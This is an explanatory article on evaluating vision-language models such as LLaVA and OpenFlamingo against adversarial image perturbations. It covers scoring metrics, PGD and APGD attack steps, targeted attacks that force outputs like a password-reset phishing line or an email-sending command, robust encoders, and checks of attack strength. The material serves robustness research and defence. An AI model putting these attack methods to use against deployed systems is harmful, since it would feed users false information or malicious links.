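# Measuring the adversarial robustness of vision-language models with a single attack

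## What a robustness score measures

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes text in reply, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about it. The model is adversarially robust to the extent that its replies stay correct when somebody has deliberately altered the image in ways a person would hardly see. Researchers usually measure this by attacking the model themselves. They take hundreds of test images, run an optimisation procedure that searches for a harmful change to each one, and feed the altered images to the model. They then score its captions and answers with the metrics they would use on ordinary images, and the result is their measure of robustness. Many papers obtain this score from a single attack in one fixed setting. How well it measures robustness depends on how well the attack searched, what the attacker was free to change, and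 what the metric counts as a wrong answer.

### How the models are built

Researchers often test two open models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. Each joins an image encoder to a large language model. The encoder turns the image into vectors, and the language model processes those vectors along with the prompt's text. Both encoders come from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts so that an image and a text about the same thing get similar vectors. According to *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the developers of both models kept CLIP's weights frozen and trained the part that connects it to the language model.

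The connection differs. LLaVA-1.5 uses a projection layer, which maps the image vectors into the input space of its language model, Vicuna. OpenFlamingo adds cross-attention layers to a language model called MPT. In these layers, according to Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, the text supplies the queries and the image supplies the keys and values, so that the text at each position can draw on the image features. Either way the model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole text y = y₁ … y_L given an image x is a product:

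p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1}, x)

Anyone who has the model's weights can compute how this probability changes with each pixel value. Attacks on open models exploit exactly that.

### What the attacker may do

An adversarial image is an ordinary image x plus a perturbation δ chosen to spoil the model's output. The usual limit on δ is the perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 4/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most four. Schlarmann and colleagues call perturbations at 2/255 completely imperceptible and think a user paying close attention could notice those at 4/255.

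The radius limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) confines the perturbation to two crossing diagonal lines that cover about 1% of the image. Scores under that attack and a full-image attack measure robustness to different kinds of perturbation, even if the radius is the same.

Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker, who knows all the model's weights and can compute gradients, which is realistic for an open model. The attacker follows the gradient in many small steps, often with APGD, which adapts its step size. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of a correct caption or answer, called the attack label, while a targeted attack raises the probability of a text the attacker has chosen. Schlarmann and Hein consider a third party who puts altered images on the web, where honest users pass them to a model and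 get back false information or a link to a malicious site.

For models like OpenFlamingo, whose prompt can contain example images with their captions, a report should also state whether the attacker can alter those examples. Schlarmann and Hein tried to make the model write "Please reset your password" at radius 1/255 with four example images in the prompt. They succeeded on 86.0% of images when they could alter the examples as well, and on 53.2% when they could alter only the image in question.

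### Robust encoders

Since both models read their images through CLIP, one defence is to replace CLIP with an encoder trained on adversarial images. Most comparisons use one of two, TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from CLIP's use as a classifier: CLIP compares an image vector with the vectors of texts such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Training searches for the perturbation that hurts this classification most and then adjusts the encoder to classify the perturbed image correctly, on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The trouble is that this loss concerns only the direction of the image vector relative to the ImageNet class names, whereas a language model reads the whole vector, length included. Captions therefore get worse even on clean images. Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE to avoid this. It needs no labels, and its loss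 is the largest squared distance that an allowed perturbation can put between the new encoder's vector and the vector that the original CLIP gives the clean image:

L(x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ_new(z) − φ_CLIP(x)‖²

An encoder with a small loss gives both a clean image and its perturbed versions nearly the same vector that the original CLIP gives the clean image, so it can be used in LLaVA or OpenFlamingo without retraining the rest of the model. The superscript in an encoder's name is its training radius in units of 1/255, so FARE⁴ was trained with a radius of 4/255. The FARE team trained the TeCoA² and TeCoA⁴ encoders in these comparisons because Mao and colleagues had not trained an encoder of the size that LLaVA needs. In a side test on a smaller encoder, the team's TeCoA training did clearly better on ImageNet than the original, which is some evidence that the baseline was fair.

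### Scoring captions

The standard captioning datasets are COCO and Flickr30k, which contain everyday photographs with five human captions each. The metric is CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), which is meant to measure how closely a caption agrees with what most people write about the image. It gives each phrase of one to four words a weight that grows with its frequency in the caption and shrinks with the number of images whose captions contain it, so "giraffe" counts for a lot and "a" for almost nothing. For each phrase length, a caption's weighted phrases form a vector. The score is the cosine similarity between that vector and the vector of each human caption, averaged over the human captions and the four phrase lengths.

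Evaluation code generally computes a variant of CIDEr called CIDEr-D. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) give its formula in *Microsoft COCO Captions*. It stops a caption from gaining by repetition, lowers the score when the caption's length differs from that of the human captions, and multiplies the result by 10. Robustness papers then report the value times 100, but it is not a percentage. When Chen and colleagues scored an extra human caption against the other five, it got 85.4 on this scale, while LLaVA-1.5 gets 115.5 on clean COCO images. LLaVA scores higher because its captions are closer to the typical one, not because it describes images better than a person. The CIDEr-D formula implies an upper bound of 1000 on this scale, which a caption could reach only if all the human captions were identical, although Schlarmann and Hein write that CIDEr has no fixed upper bound.

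The bottom of the scale matters more here. The lowest possible score is zero, but a useless caption usually scores slightly higher because captions share common words. Schlarmann and Hein shuffled 1,000 human COCO captions among their images 100 times and got an average score of 3.01, with a standard deviation of 0.81. A score of about 3 therefore means that the captions fit the images no better than captions of other images would. Their attack at 4/255 lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 84.01 on clean images to 1.69. The gap between 1.69 and 3.01 shows only that some outputs no longer resembled COCO captions at all, such as one that just repeated the words "spider web".

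CIDEr can also fall even when the model understands the image as well as before. CIDEr-D gives no credit for synonyms, and because it does not reduce words to their stems, "dogs" does not match "dog". Under its length penalty, a caption 12 words longer than the human one keeps about 14% of its score, and one 18 words longer keeps about 1%. An attack that only made captions longer would therefore appear to do severe damage. Anyone who runs an evaluation should read a few dozen of the outputs before relying on the score.

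### Scoring answers

Four question datasets come up often. According to *Towards Models that Can See and Read* (2023), VQAv2 has about 1.1 million questions on 204,721 COCO images, with ten human answers to each question. TextVQA, from *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (2019), has 45,336 questions that require reading text in the picture, such as a sign or a label. OK-VQA questions require knowledge from outside the image, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about photographs.

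All four use VQA accuracy, which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, defined to allow for disagreement among people:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Before comparing answers, the code puts them in lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. A common refinement, set out in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017), is to compute the score on each of the ten groups of nine people and take the average. Suppose the question is "What colour is the cat?" and six people wrote "white", two "tan", one "off-white" and one "grey". A model that answers "white" scores 1. "Tan" scores 0.6, because eight of the ten groups contain both people who wrote it and give 2/3, while the other two contain only one of them and give 1/3. "Off-white" scores 0.3. "It is a white cat" scores 0, because nobody wrote exactly that.

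The last case is the metric's best-known defect. The survey *Visual question answering* (2025) gives the example of "dog" failing to match "dogs". An attack that turns a short answer into a sentence therefore counts as a full success, even if the sentence is correct. The metric can also miss successful attacks. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an earlier survey, points out that when three people said "yes" and three said "no", both answers get full marks, so an attack that flips one into the other doesn't lower the model's score. On VizWiz, Schlarmann and Hein found that the human answers often include "unanswerable" alongside an accurate answer, so a model that can no longer interpret the image after an attack may still score points by answering "unanswerable".

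A model that cannot see the image still answers some questions correctly. In the first VQA dataset, the 2016 survey reports, a model that always said "yes" would have scored 71% on yes/no questions, though "yes" was the majority answer to only 58% of them. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). VQAv2 reduced this advantage by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers, as *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) explains, but some guesses are surely still right. An attack that only hid the image would therefore leave the model with a fair part of its accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the VQAv2 accuracy of LLaVA with the plain CLIP encoder from 74.5% to 0.0% at 4/255, which is lower than hiding the image should produce, so their perturbations must have steered the model towards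 wrong answers.

### Success rates, similarity scores and judges

Some papers report an attack success rate instead. For a targeted attack, this is the share of images on which the output contains the attacker's text. For an untargeted attack, it is the share on which the output becomes wrong, which requires defining "wrong" and deciding how to count images the model got wrong before the attack. The targeted rate is easy to check, but a low rate doesn't mean that the model still describes images well under attack. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA with the TeCoA⁴ encoder output six chosen texts at 4/255 and never succeeded. With the same encoder and radius, an untargeted attack lowered the CIDEr score on COCO from 88.3 to 35.3.

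A low success rate may also be due to the attack. *MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025) tabulates the success rates of image attacks on models that match pictures with captions. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on the model used to compute the perturbations, but the same images succeeded between 3% and 23% of the time on other models. The lower rates do not show that those other models are robust.

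CLIP-based similarity compares a caption with the image or with another text by taking the cosine between their CLIP vectors, instead of matching words. This gives credit for synonyms, but if the evaluator scores the caption against the altered image, the attack can affect CLIP too. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, CLIP's accuracy as an ImageNet classifier fell from 74.9% to 0.0% at radius 2/255. A false caption could then score well because CLIP makes the same mistake as the model built on it. Scoring against the clean image removes that problem, but a caption with a small but decisive error may still score high. Agrawal and colleagues rejected word-vector similarity as a metric for answers for a similar reason: it puts "left" close to "right". Anyone using CLIP-based similarity should at least measure how high shuffled captions score, as Schlarmann and Hein did for CIDEr.

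The newest option is to ask a language model whether the output is right. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade captions for consistency and answers for correctness under a fixed prompt and rubric, arguing that exact matching and word overlap often miss changes in meaning. Their attack lowered the grades by up to 58.6 points for captions and 44.25 for answers. Such a judge handles synonyms and full sentences well, but it makes mistakes, and its grades are comparable only with others from the same judge, prompt and rubric. The grades also depend on what the judge compares. If it checks the attacked caption against the model's own clean caption, it will grade a mistake present in both as consistent.

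### The worst-case score

Whatever the metric, the quantity of interest is how low an attacker could push it. Write s_i(δ) for the score the model gets on image i after someone adds the perturbation δ. The worst-case score at radius ε is the average, over the n test images, of the lowest score that any allowed perturbation can cause:

W(ε) = (1/n) · Σ_i min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of s_i(δ)

An image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so an attack can try only some of the allowed perturbations. It returns one for each image, and the score under that perturbation cannot be lower than the minimum over all allowed perturbations. The same is true of the average over images, so the score under any attack is an upper bound on W(ε). The bound may be close to W(ε) or far above it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

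If a second attack runs on the same images, taking the lower of the two scores for each image gives a bound on the worst case at least as close as either attack gives alone, since both perturbations were allowed. Suppose the first attack leaves scores of 1, 0 and 0.6 on three questions, and the second leaves 0.3, 1 and 0.6. The attacks average 0.53 and 0.63, but the image-by-image minima are 0.3, 0 and 0.6, which average 0.30. Ensemble evaluations combine scores in this way. The true worst case might still be lower, say 0.10.

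The worst-case score also cannot rise as the radius grows. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so the minimum at 4/255 is taken over a larger set. Leaving the image unchanged is always allowed, so W(ε) is at most the clean score. A measured score can rise with the radius, but only if the search failed to find the minimum at the larger radius.

The argument holds only for a metric that averages the scores of single images, such as VQA accuracy. CIDEr is also such an average as long as the rarity weights of the phrases stay fixed; the weights would all be zero if they were computed from one image's captions alone. BLEU, an older metric, is not, because it pools phrase counts over the whole test set before computing a score. The bound also applies only to the tested images. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 500 images per dataset but computed clean scores on all available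 ones, so part of any difference between the two scores may come from the choice of images. With 500 images, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of up to two points.

A low score under attack shows that damaging images exist, and no later experiment can overturn that, provided the score reflects bad outputs and not a quirk of the metric. Because the score is only an upper bound on robustness, a high score may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Schlarmann and colleagues ran targeted attacks on LLaVA with plain CLIP at 2/255 and succeeded on 59.3% of images after 500 steps. Had they stopped there, they could have reported that the model resists about 40% of attacks, but after 10,000 steps the success rate was 100%.

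The same team tested LLaVA-1.5 with several attacks run in sequence, so the resulting bounds on its robustness are tighter than any one of those attacks would have given.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA² | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
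| FARE² | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

At 4/255, CLIP's captions score the same as shuffled captions, so a better attack could add nothing of interest. For FARE⁴, the table shows that the worst-case CIDEr score at 4/255 on these images is at most 40.9, and it could be much lower. The ranking of the robust encoders is also uncertain. FARE⁴ scores 5.6 points higher than TeCoA⁴ on COCO at that radius, but both figures are upper bounds. If the attacks happened to work less well against FARE⁴, its true worst-case score could be below TeCoA⁴'s.

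## Running a single-attack evaluation

To produce scores like these, a researcher must first choose the test images, prompt, radius, attack label, loss, optimiser and number of steps. The researcher then runs the attack, uses the model to generate text from the altered images, and scores that text with the metric. Many researchers make these choices much as Schlarmann and Hein did in 2023, when they attacked OpenFlamingo-9B, which has nine billion parameters.

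### Images, prompt and radius

Schlarmann and Hein drew 1,000 examples each from COCO and Flickr30k for captioning, and from OK-VQA and VizWiz for question answering. Later evaluations often use 500, as *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) does when testing LLaVA with larger robust encoders. Using 1,000 instead of 500 lowers the standard error by about 30%. The sample should be random, and the clean score should come from the same images as the score under attack. Images that the model gets wrong without an attack should stay in the sample, because dropping them usually raises both scores and makes the scores useless for comparison with other people's results.

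The captioning prompt was an image marker followed by "Output:", and the question prompt ended in "Short Answer:". OpenFlamingo sometimes finished its caption, wrote "Output:" again and kept going, so Schlarmann and Hein cut the text off where the word reappeared. Without the cut, CIDEr's length penalty would have lowered the clean score for a reason unrelated to the image.

The rest came from the OpenFlamingo developers' evaluation script, which *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) describes. Its "zero-shot" prompt contains two worked examples without their images. The model generates text with beam search, which keeps the three most probable partial texts at every step, and stops after 20 tokens for a caption or five for an answer. These settings all affect the scores. Gao and colleagues report clean zero-shot scores of 79.5 on COCO and 27.5 on VizWiz for the 9B model, while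 Schlarmann and Hein got 84.01 and 17.94, perhaps because their samples and prompts differed. It helps to run the clean evaluation first and compare the score with published figures. If it is far too low, something is wrong with the prompt or the text generation, and attack results won't mean much until that is fixed.

Schlarmann and Hein used radii of 1/255 and 4/255. Papers on robust encoders tend to go higher, and *Robust-LLaVA* uses 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The code has to apply the radius to the pixel values before the model's preprocessing. CLIP's preprocessing divides each colour value by roughly 0.27, so a radius of 4/255 applied after that division is equivalent to only about 1/255 in the original pixel values.

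### The loss and the attack label

An attack cannot optimise CIDEr or VQA accuracy directly. Both depend on the words that the model finally picks, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves those words as they were, so there is no gradient to follow. The attack works on the probability of a fixed text instead. Let x be the image, c the text of the prompt and y = y₁ … y_L the attack label. The untargeted attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes the label least probable:

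maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: −Σ_l log p(y_l | y₁ … y_{l−1}, c, x + δ)

This quantity is the negative log-likelihood of the label. It is zero when the model is certain to write y, and it grows without limit as the probability of y approaches zero. The model computes every term in one pass, because each token's probability depends on the earlier tokens of the label, which are already known.

The targeted attack has the same form, with a text ŷ of the attacker's choosing and a minimum in place of the maximum:

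minimise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: −Σ_l log p(ŷ_l | ŷ₁ … ŷ_{l−1}, c, x + δ)

If the attacker can also alter example images in the prompt, both problems include a perturbation for each of those images.

The loss is only a proxy for the score, and it can rise without the score getting worse. Suppose the label is "a dog" and the model gives its two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. An attack that lowers the first probability to 0.01 and leaves the second alone raises the loss to 4.83, but the model might now write "the dog", which is also correct. So the evaluator has to generate new text from the attacked image and score that text.

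A targeted attack has to make every token of the target likely, so longer targets are harder. In the zero-shot setting at 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein made the model write "Please reset your password" on 51.66% of COCO images, but "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" on only 4.00%. The average BLEU-4 score between the longer target and the outputs was about 10 out of 100, which suggests that most failed outputs were not close to the target. At 4/255, the success rates were 100% and 83.8%.

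Targeted attacks need so many steps that researchers run them on few images. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps on 25 images for each target text, and *Robust-LLaVA* adopts the same step and image counts with three target texts. One such attack takes about two hours per image on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

An untargeted attack needs a label, and the datasets offer several for each image. Schlarmann and Hein used one of the human captions for COCO and Flickr30k and one of the human answers for OK-VQA. On VizWiz, "unanswerable" is so common among the human answers that this method would often have chosen it as the label. The attack would then push the model away from declining to answer and perhaps towards the accurate answer. They therefore sampled a different answer unless more than half of the ten human answers were "unanswerable".

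An attack on any single label can move the model to a different answer that also counts as correct, for instance from "white" to "off-white". Attacking several labels in turn reduces this problem but requires several runs.

### One step of PGD

The basic optimiser is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it to attack and train image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with this update:

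x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k)) )

Here L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves every pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. The run starts from the original image or a random point within the radius. For a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus.

The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. For a small change d, the loss rises by about Σ g_i · d_i, where g_i is the gradient for pixel value i. If each d_i can be at most α in size, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full α in the direction of its own gradient. A pixel value with a weak gradient therefore moves as far as one with a strong gradient.

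Here is one step in the middle of a run, with a radius of 4/255 and a step size of 2/255. Pixel values are on the 0–255 scale, and the gradient is the change in loss per unit.

| Original value | Current value | Gradient | After the step | Allowed range | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 121 | +0.003 | 123 | 116 to 124 | 123 |
| 200 | 203 | +0.0001 | 205 | 196 to 204 | 204 |
| 254 | 254 | +0.005 | 256 | 250 to 255 | 255 |
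| 37 | 36 | −0.02 | 34 | 33 to 41 | 34 |

The first and last values take the full step of 2. The second moves only 1 before it reaches the limit set by the radius. The third also moves only 1, because it reaches 255, the top of the colour scale, although the radius alone would have allowed 258. The expected rise in loss is 0.003 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 + 0.005 × 1 + 0.02 × 2, or about 0.051. This is small, but the image has hundreds of thousands of such values, and they all change at once.

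The attack computes pixel values as real numbers, but an image file stores integers. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which runs PGD on Gemma-3-12B and three other recent models, projects onto both ranges in the table and then stores the result as an 8-bit image. Anyone claiming that an attacker could put the image on a website should do the same and compute the score from the stored file. Rounding erases any change smaller than half a unit, so it matters most at 1/255, where no change can exceed one unit. Schlarmann and Hein didn't test rounding, but they removed the smallest 40% of the pixel changes from their images. This raised the COCO score from 9.59 to 24.99 at 1/255, but at 4/255 the score was still only 3.65.

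To study the loss maxima that PGD finds, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small pictures. For each image, the runs ended at different perturbations but with similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, though they granted that isolated ones might exist. The conjecture is encouraging for anyone who can run only one attack, but the evidence comes from small classifiers and from runs that continued until the loss stopped rising.

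### How APGD sets its step size

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Steps that are too large make the values jump back and forth across the allowed range, while steps that are too small leave the run stuck near its starting point or out of steps before it finds a strong attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed Auto-PGD (APGD), which requires the user to choose only the number of steps. It begins with large steps to explore and reduces their size when progress slows.

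Each APGD step first computes the point u that PGD would move to with the current step size η, and then mixes in some of the previous movement, which is called momentum:

u = Π( x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k)) )

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + 0.75 · (u − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_{k−1}) )

For example, a pixel value might have just gone from 119 to 121 with a step size of 2. If the gradient still points upwards, u is 123, and the new value is 121 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 123. If the gradient has reversed, u is 119, and the new value is 121 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 120. Momentum halves the reversal in this case, which damps the jumping that large steps cause.

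At fixed checkpoints, APGD tests whether the step size still works. The first comes after 22% of the steps. The gaps then shrink by three percentage points each time, down to a minimum of six, which puts the others at 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99%. In a run of 500 steps, the first test is at step 110. APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
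2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

The second condition detects runs in which most steps raise the loss slightly but occasional large drops cancel the gains, so the highest loss found stops increasing. Each time APGD halves the step size, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far. It returns the highest-loss image from the whole run, which may not be the last one.

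Because the checkpoints are fractions of the budget, the first 100 steps of a 500-step run differ from a 100-step run. The longer run is still taking large steps when the shorter one is finishing with small ones. To compare budgets, an evaluator has to start a new run for each.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 classifiers trained to be robust. With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. It reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the most successful fixed setting. A well-chosen fixed step size is therefore nearly as good, and APGD's main benefit is that the step size doesn't have to be tuned for each new model.

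Even so, the automatic setting didn't suit OpenFlamingo perfectly. Croce and Hein start with a step size of 2ε, which Schlarmann and Hein reduced to ε because they saw that this made the attack stronger. They give no figures or explanation, but the reason may be that the allowed range is 2ε wide. Before momentum is applied, a value at one end of the range whose gradient has changed sign moves all the way to the other end with a step of 2ε, but only to the middle with a step of ε. Schlarmann and colleagues kept the smaller step in their 2024 tests of robust encoders. A reader who wants to reproduce the attack needs to know this setting, which "we used APGD" leaves out.

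### The 2023 results

Schlarmann and Hein ran APGD for 500 steps in single precision (32-bit arithmetic), with one label per image. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the model, so a single dataset at a single radius took half a million of each. They write that 500 steps was the most they could run and that they expected more steps to strengthen the attack. The zero-shot results below are CIDEr scores for the first two datasets and VQA accuracy for the others.

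| Dataset | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA | 34.72 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| VizWiz | 17.94 | 3.05 | 2.06 |

Most of the drop in CIDEr score occurs at a radius of 1/255, where no pixel value changes by more than one unit. Schlarmann and Hein also printed outputs they had not hand-picked, which leave little doubt that the scores reflect bad captions rather than a quirk of CIDEr. At that radius, the model described a herd of horses in a field as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket, and a plate of Japanese food as Serena Williams and her husband.

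Putting four example images with captions in the prompt raised the clean COCO score to 94.56 but hardly protected the model. At 1/255, the score fell to 11.30 when the attacker could alter only the query image and to 11.09 when it could alter the examples as well. On OK-VQA at 4/255, the attacker with more freedom left the higher score, 1.22 compared with 1.12. It could have left the examples alone and done just as well as the restricted attacker, so at least one of its searches must have missed a better perturbation. The difference is only about one question in a thousand and doesn't affect the conclusion here, but it shows that an attack can fall short of the worst case even when it brings the score close to zero.

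### From undefended to defended models

One attack was enough for Schlarmann and Hein to show that small perturbations break OpenFlamingo, because a single successful attack proves that such perturbations exist. A stronger attack could have lowered the COCO score at 1/255 by at most another 9.59 points, which would not have changed the conclusion. All the shortcuts in the protocol (one label, one run, a budget set by the available hardware) could only have made the model look more robust than it was.

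When evaluating a defended model, the researcher instead wants to show that harmful perturbations are rare or absent, so every shortcut in the evaluation makes the model look more robust. Mądry and colleagues warned in 2017 that one can never be certain that an attack has found the most damaging example.

The protocol still spread to defended models because it was ready to use, it needed no redesign for a new encoder, and a new defence is easiest to compare with older ones when everyone runs the same attack. When Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE, they built a stronger sequence of attacks from the 2023 attack and kept the original as the single attack for comparison. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) follows the same line of work and reports a single APGD attack alongside an ensemble. Its single attack runs for 100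 steps in half precision (16-bit arithmetic) on 500 images per dataset, which takes considerably less compute than the 2023 attack.

Others went back to plain PGD. *PDA* (2026), which proposes a defence that paraphrases and splits up the question, uses PGD as its standard white-box attack and also runs it on LLaVA with the TeCoA and FARE encoders. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applies untargeted PGD to two undefended models on 500 VQAv2 questions. One of these models, LLaVA-1.5-13B, scored 87.4% on clean images and at least 51.4% at radii of 128/255 and above. At 128/255, an attacker can turn any photograph uniformly grey. Schlarmann and colleagues had reduced the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B to 0.0% on the same dataset at 4/255, so the larger model's score almost certainly reflects a weak attack.

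Malik and colleagues found that their single attack at 4/255 lowered the COCO score of LLaVA with the plain CLIP encoder from 121.30 to 12.86. With a FARE⁴ encoder that they had retrained for larger images, the score fell from 108.69 to 67.22. The model with the plain encoder has already clearly failed, and a better attack could lower its score by at most another 12.86 points. The case for the defence, however, depends on how far a better attack would lower the remaining 67.22.

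## Checking whether the attack is at full strength

Malik and colleagues measured a score of 67.22 for FARE⁴, which is an upper bound on the worst-case score. To check whether the bound is loose, an evaluator can change one setting of the attack and rerun it on the same images. If the score clearly falls, the original attack was not at full strength. If no change lowers it, there is some reason to trust the score, but no proof. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that computing the worst case exactly is usually intractable, so in practice evaluators can only compare attacks with one another.

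Carlini and colleagues also warn against running even the best attack with its default settings. Its developers tuned those settings on older defences, so the settings may work badly on a new one. Many researchers have ignored such advice. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues count 13 defences that came out after such guidelines and whose evaluations still overstated their robustness.

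### Faults in the gradient or the code

Pintor and colleagues turned the common causes of attack failure into six automated tests. They developed the tests for classifiers, but most apply to vision-language models with little change.

| Fault | Sign of the fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Treat that part as the identity when computing the gradient |
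| The gradient is mostly noise | At 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of the image, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over the random variation |
| The attack throws away its best image | The last image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Keep the best image of the run |
| The run ends too early | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
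| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools the simplified model used for the attack, but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the loss |
| The search is stuck in a flat region | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The first two tests come before the attack and use a small random sample, because a full run with a broken gradient wastes all the compute. Even one failing image is reason to check the gradient. A common cause of failure is code that rounds the image to whole pixel values before it reaches the encoder. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD leaves the image unchanged.

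Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used Python libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) can discard the best image found during the run. APGD avoids this by returning the image with the highest loss, but that image may not be the one with the lowest score. An evaluator can check by saving the image at several points in the run, generating text from each, and seeing whether an earlier one lowered the score more than the one APGD returned.

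Two further checks take very little compute. With a perturbation radius of zero, the attack code should give exactly the clean score. If it doesn't, something other than the perturbation is changing the output. With random noise at the full radius, the score should stay well above the score under attack. If noise does as much damage as the attack, the gradient is not usefully guiding the search. A high score under noise is not evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random tries, where a million tries would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

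### More steps

Schlarmann and Hein ran attacks of six different lengths on the undefended OpenFlamingo, using 100 COCO images and a radius of 1/255.

| APGD steps | CIDEr under the untargeted attack | Success of the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

Stopping after 10 steps would have led to the badly mistaken conclusions that the model keeps a good part of its captioning ability and that nobody can make it write a chosen text. The CIDEr column also shows no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in steps roughly halved the score, even between 500 and 5,000 steps. At that rate, doubling the steps lowers the score by only about a fifth, which is easy to mistake for convergence when the score is already small. Increasing the steps tenfold on a few dozen images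 is therefore a better test of convergence than doubling them on all the images.

The comparison has to use the same images throughout. With 500 steps at the same radius, Schlarmann and Hein got a CIDEr score of 9.59 on their main sample of 1,000 images and 15.72 on these 100. That difference is larger than the effect of going from 500 steps to 1,000. The choice of images may explain it, and so may CIDEr's rarity weights if the code computes them from the test captions.

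The number of steps an attack needs depends on the radius and the target text. When Schlarmann and colleagues ran targeted attacks on LLaVA with plain CLIP, 500 steps always succeeded at 4/255. At 2/255, the success rate averaged over six target texts was 59.3% after 500 steps and 100% after 10,000. At this smaller radius, the 500-step attack produced "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore" on all 25 images, but an email-sending command on only 7. An evaluator who had tried only the email command would have put the success rate at 28%. A 10-step attack would probably have succeeded on almost no images, since 10 steps gave no successes on OpenFlamingo, and the evaluator would have called a defenceless model robust.

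Even 1,000 steps can be too few against a defended model. In *SLADE*, which proposes another robust encoder, Hossain and Imteaj ran targeted attacks at 4/255, using two target texts on ten images each. Against TeCoA⁴, none of the 20 attempts succeeded with 1,000 steps, but three (15%) succeeded with 20,000. A 10-step baseline would almost certainly have found 0% as well. Twenty attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the three successes prove that the 1,000-step attack missed perturbations that exist.

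Against FARE⁴ and the new encoder, SLADE⁴, the success rate stayed at zero for both lengths. That isn't very reassuring, because an attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail 20 times in a row in about one in 20 experiments. The captions did get worse, though. With FARE⁴, the CIDEr score fell from 88.4 after 1,000 steps to 82.7 after 20,000, so the longer run was still finding more harmful images even though none produced the target text. The success rate didn't show this progress, which is a good reason to record the loss or a caption score as well.

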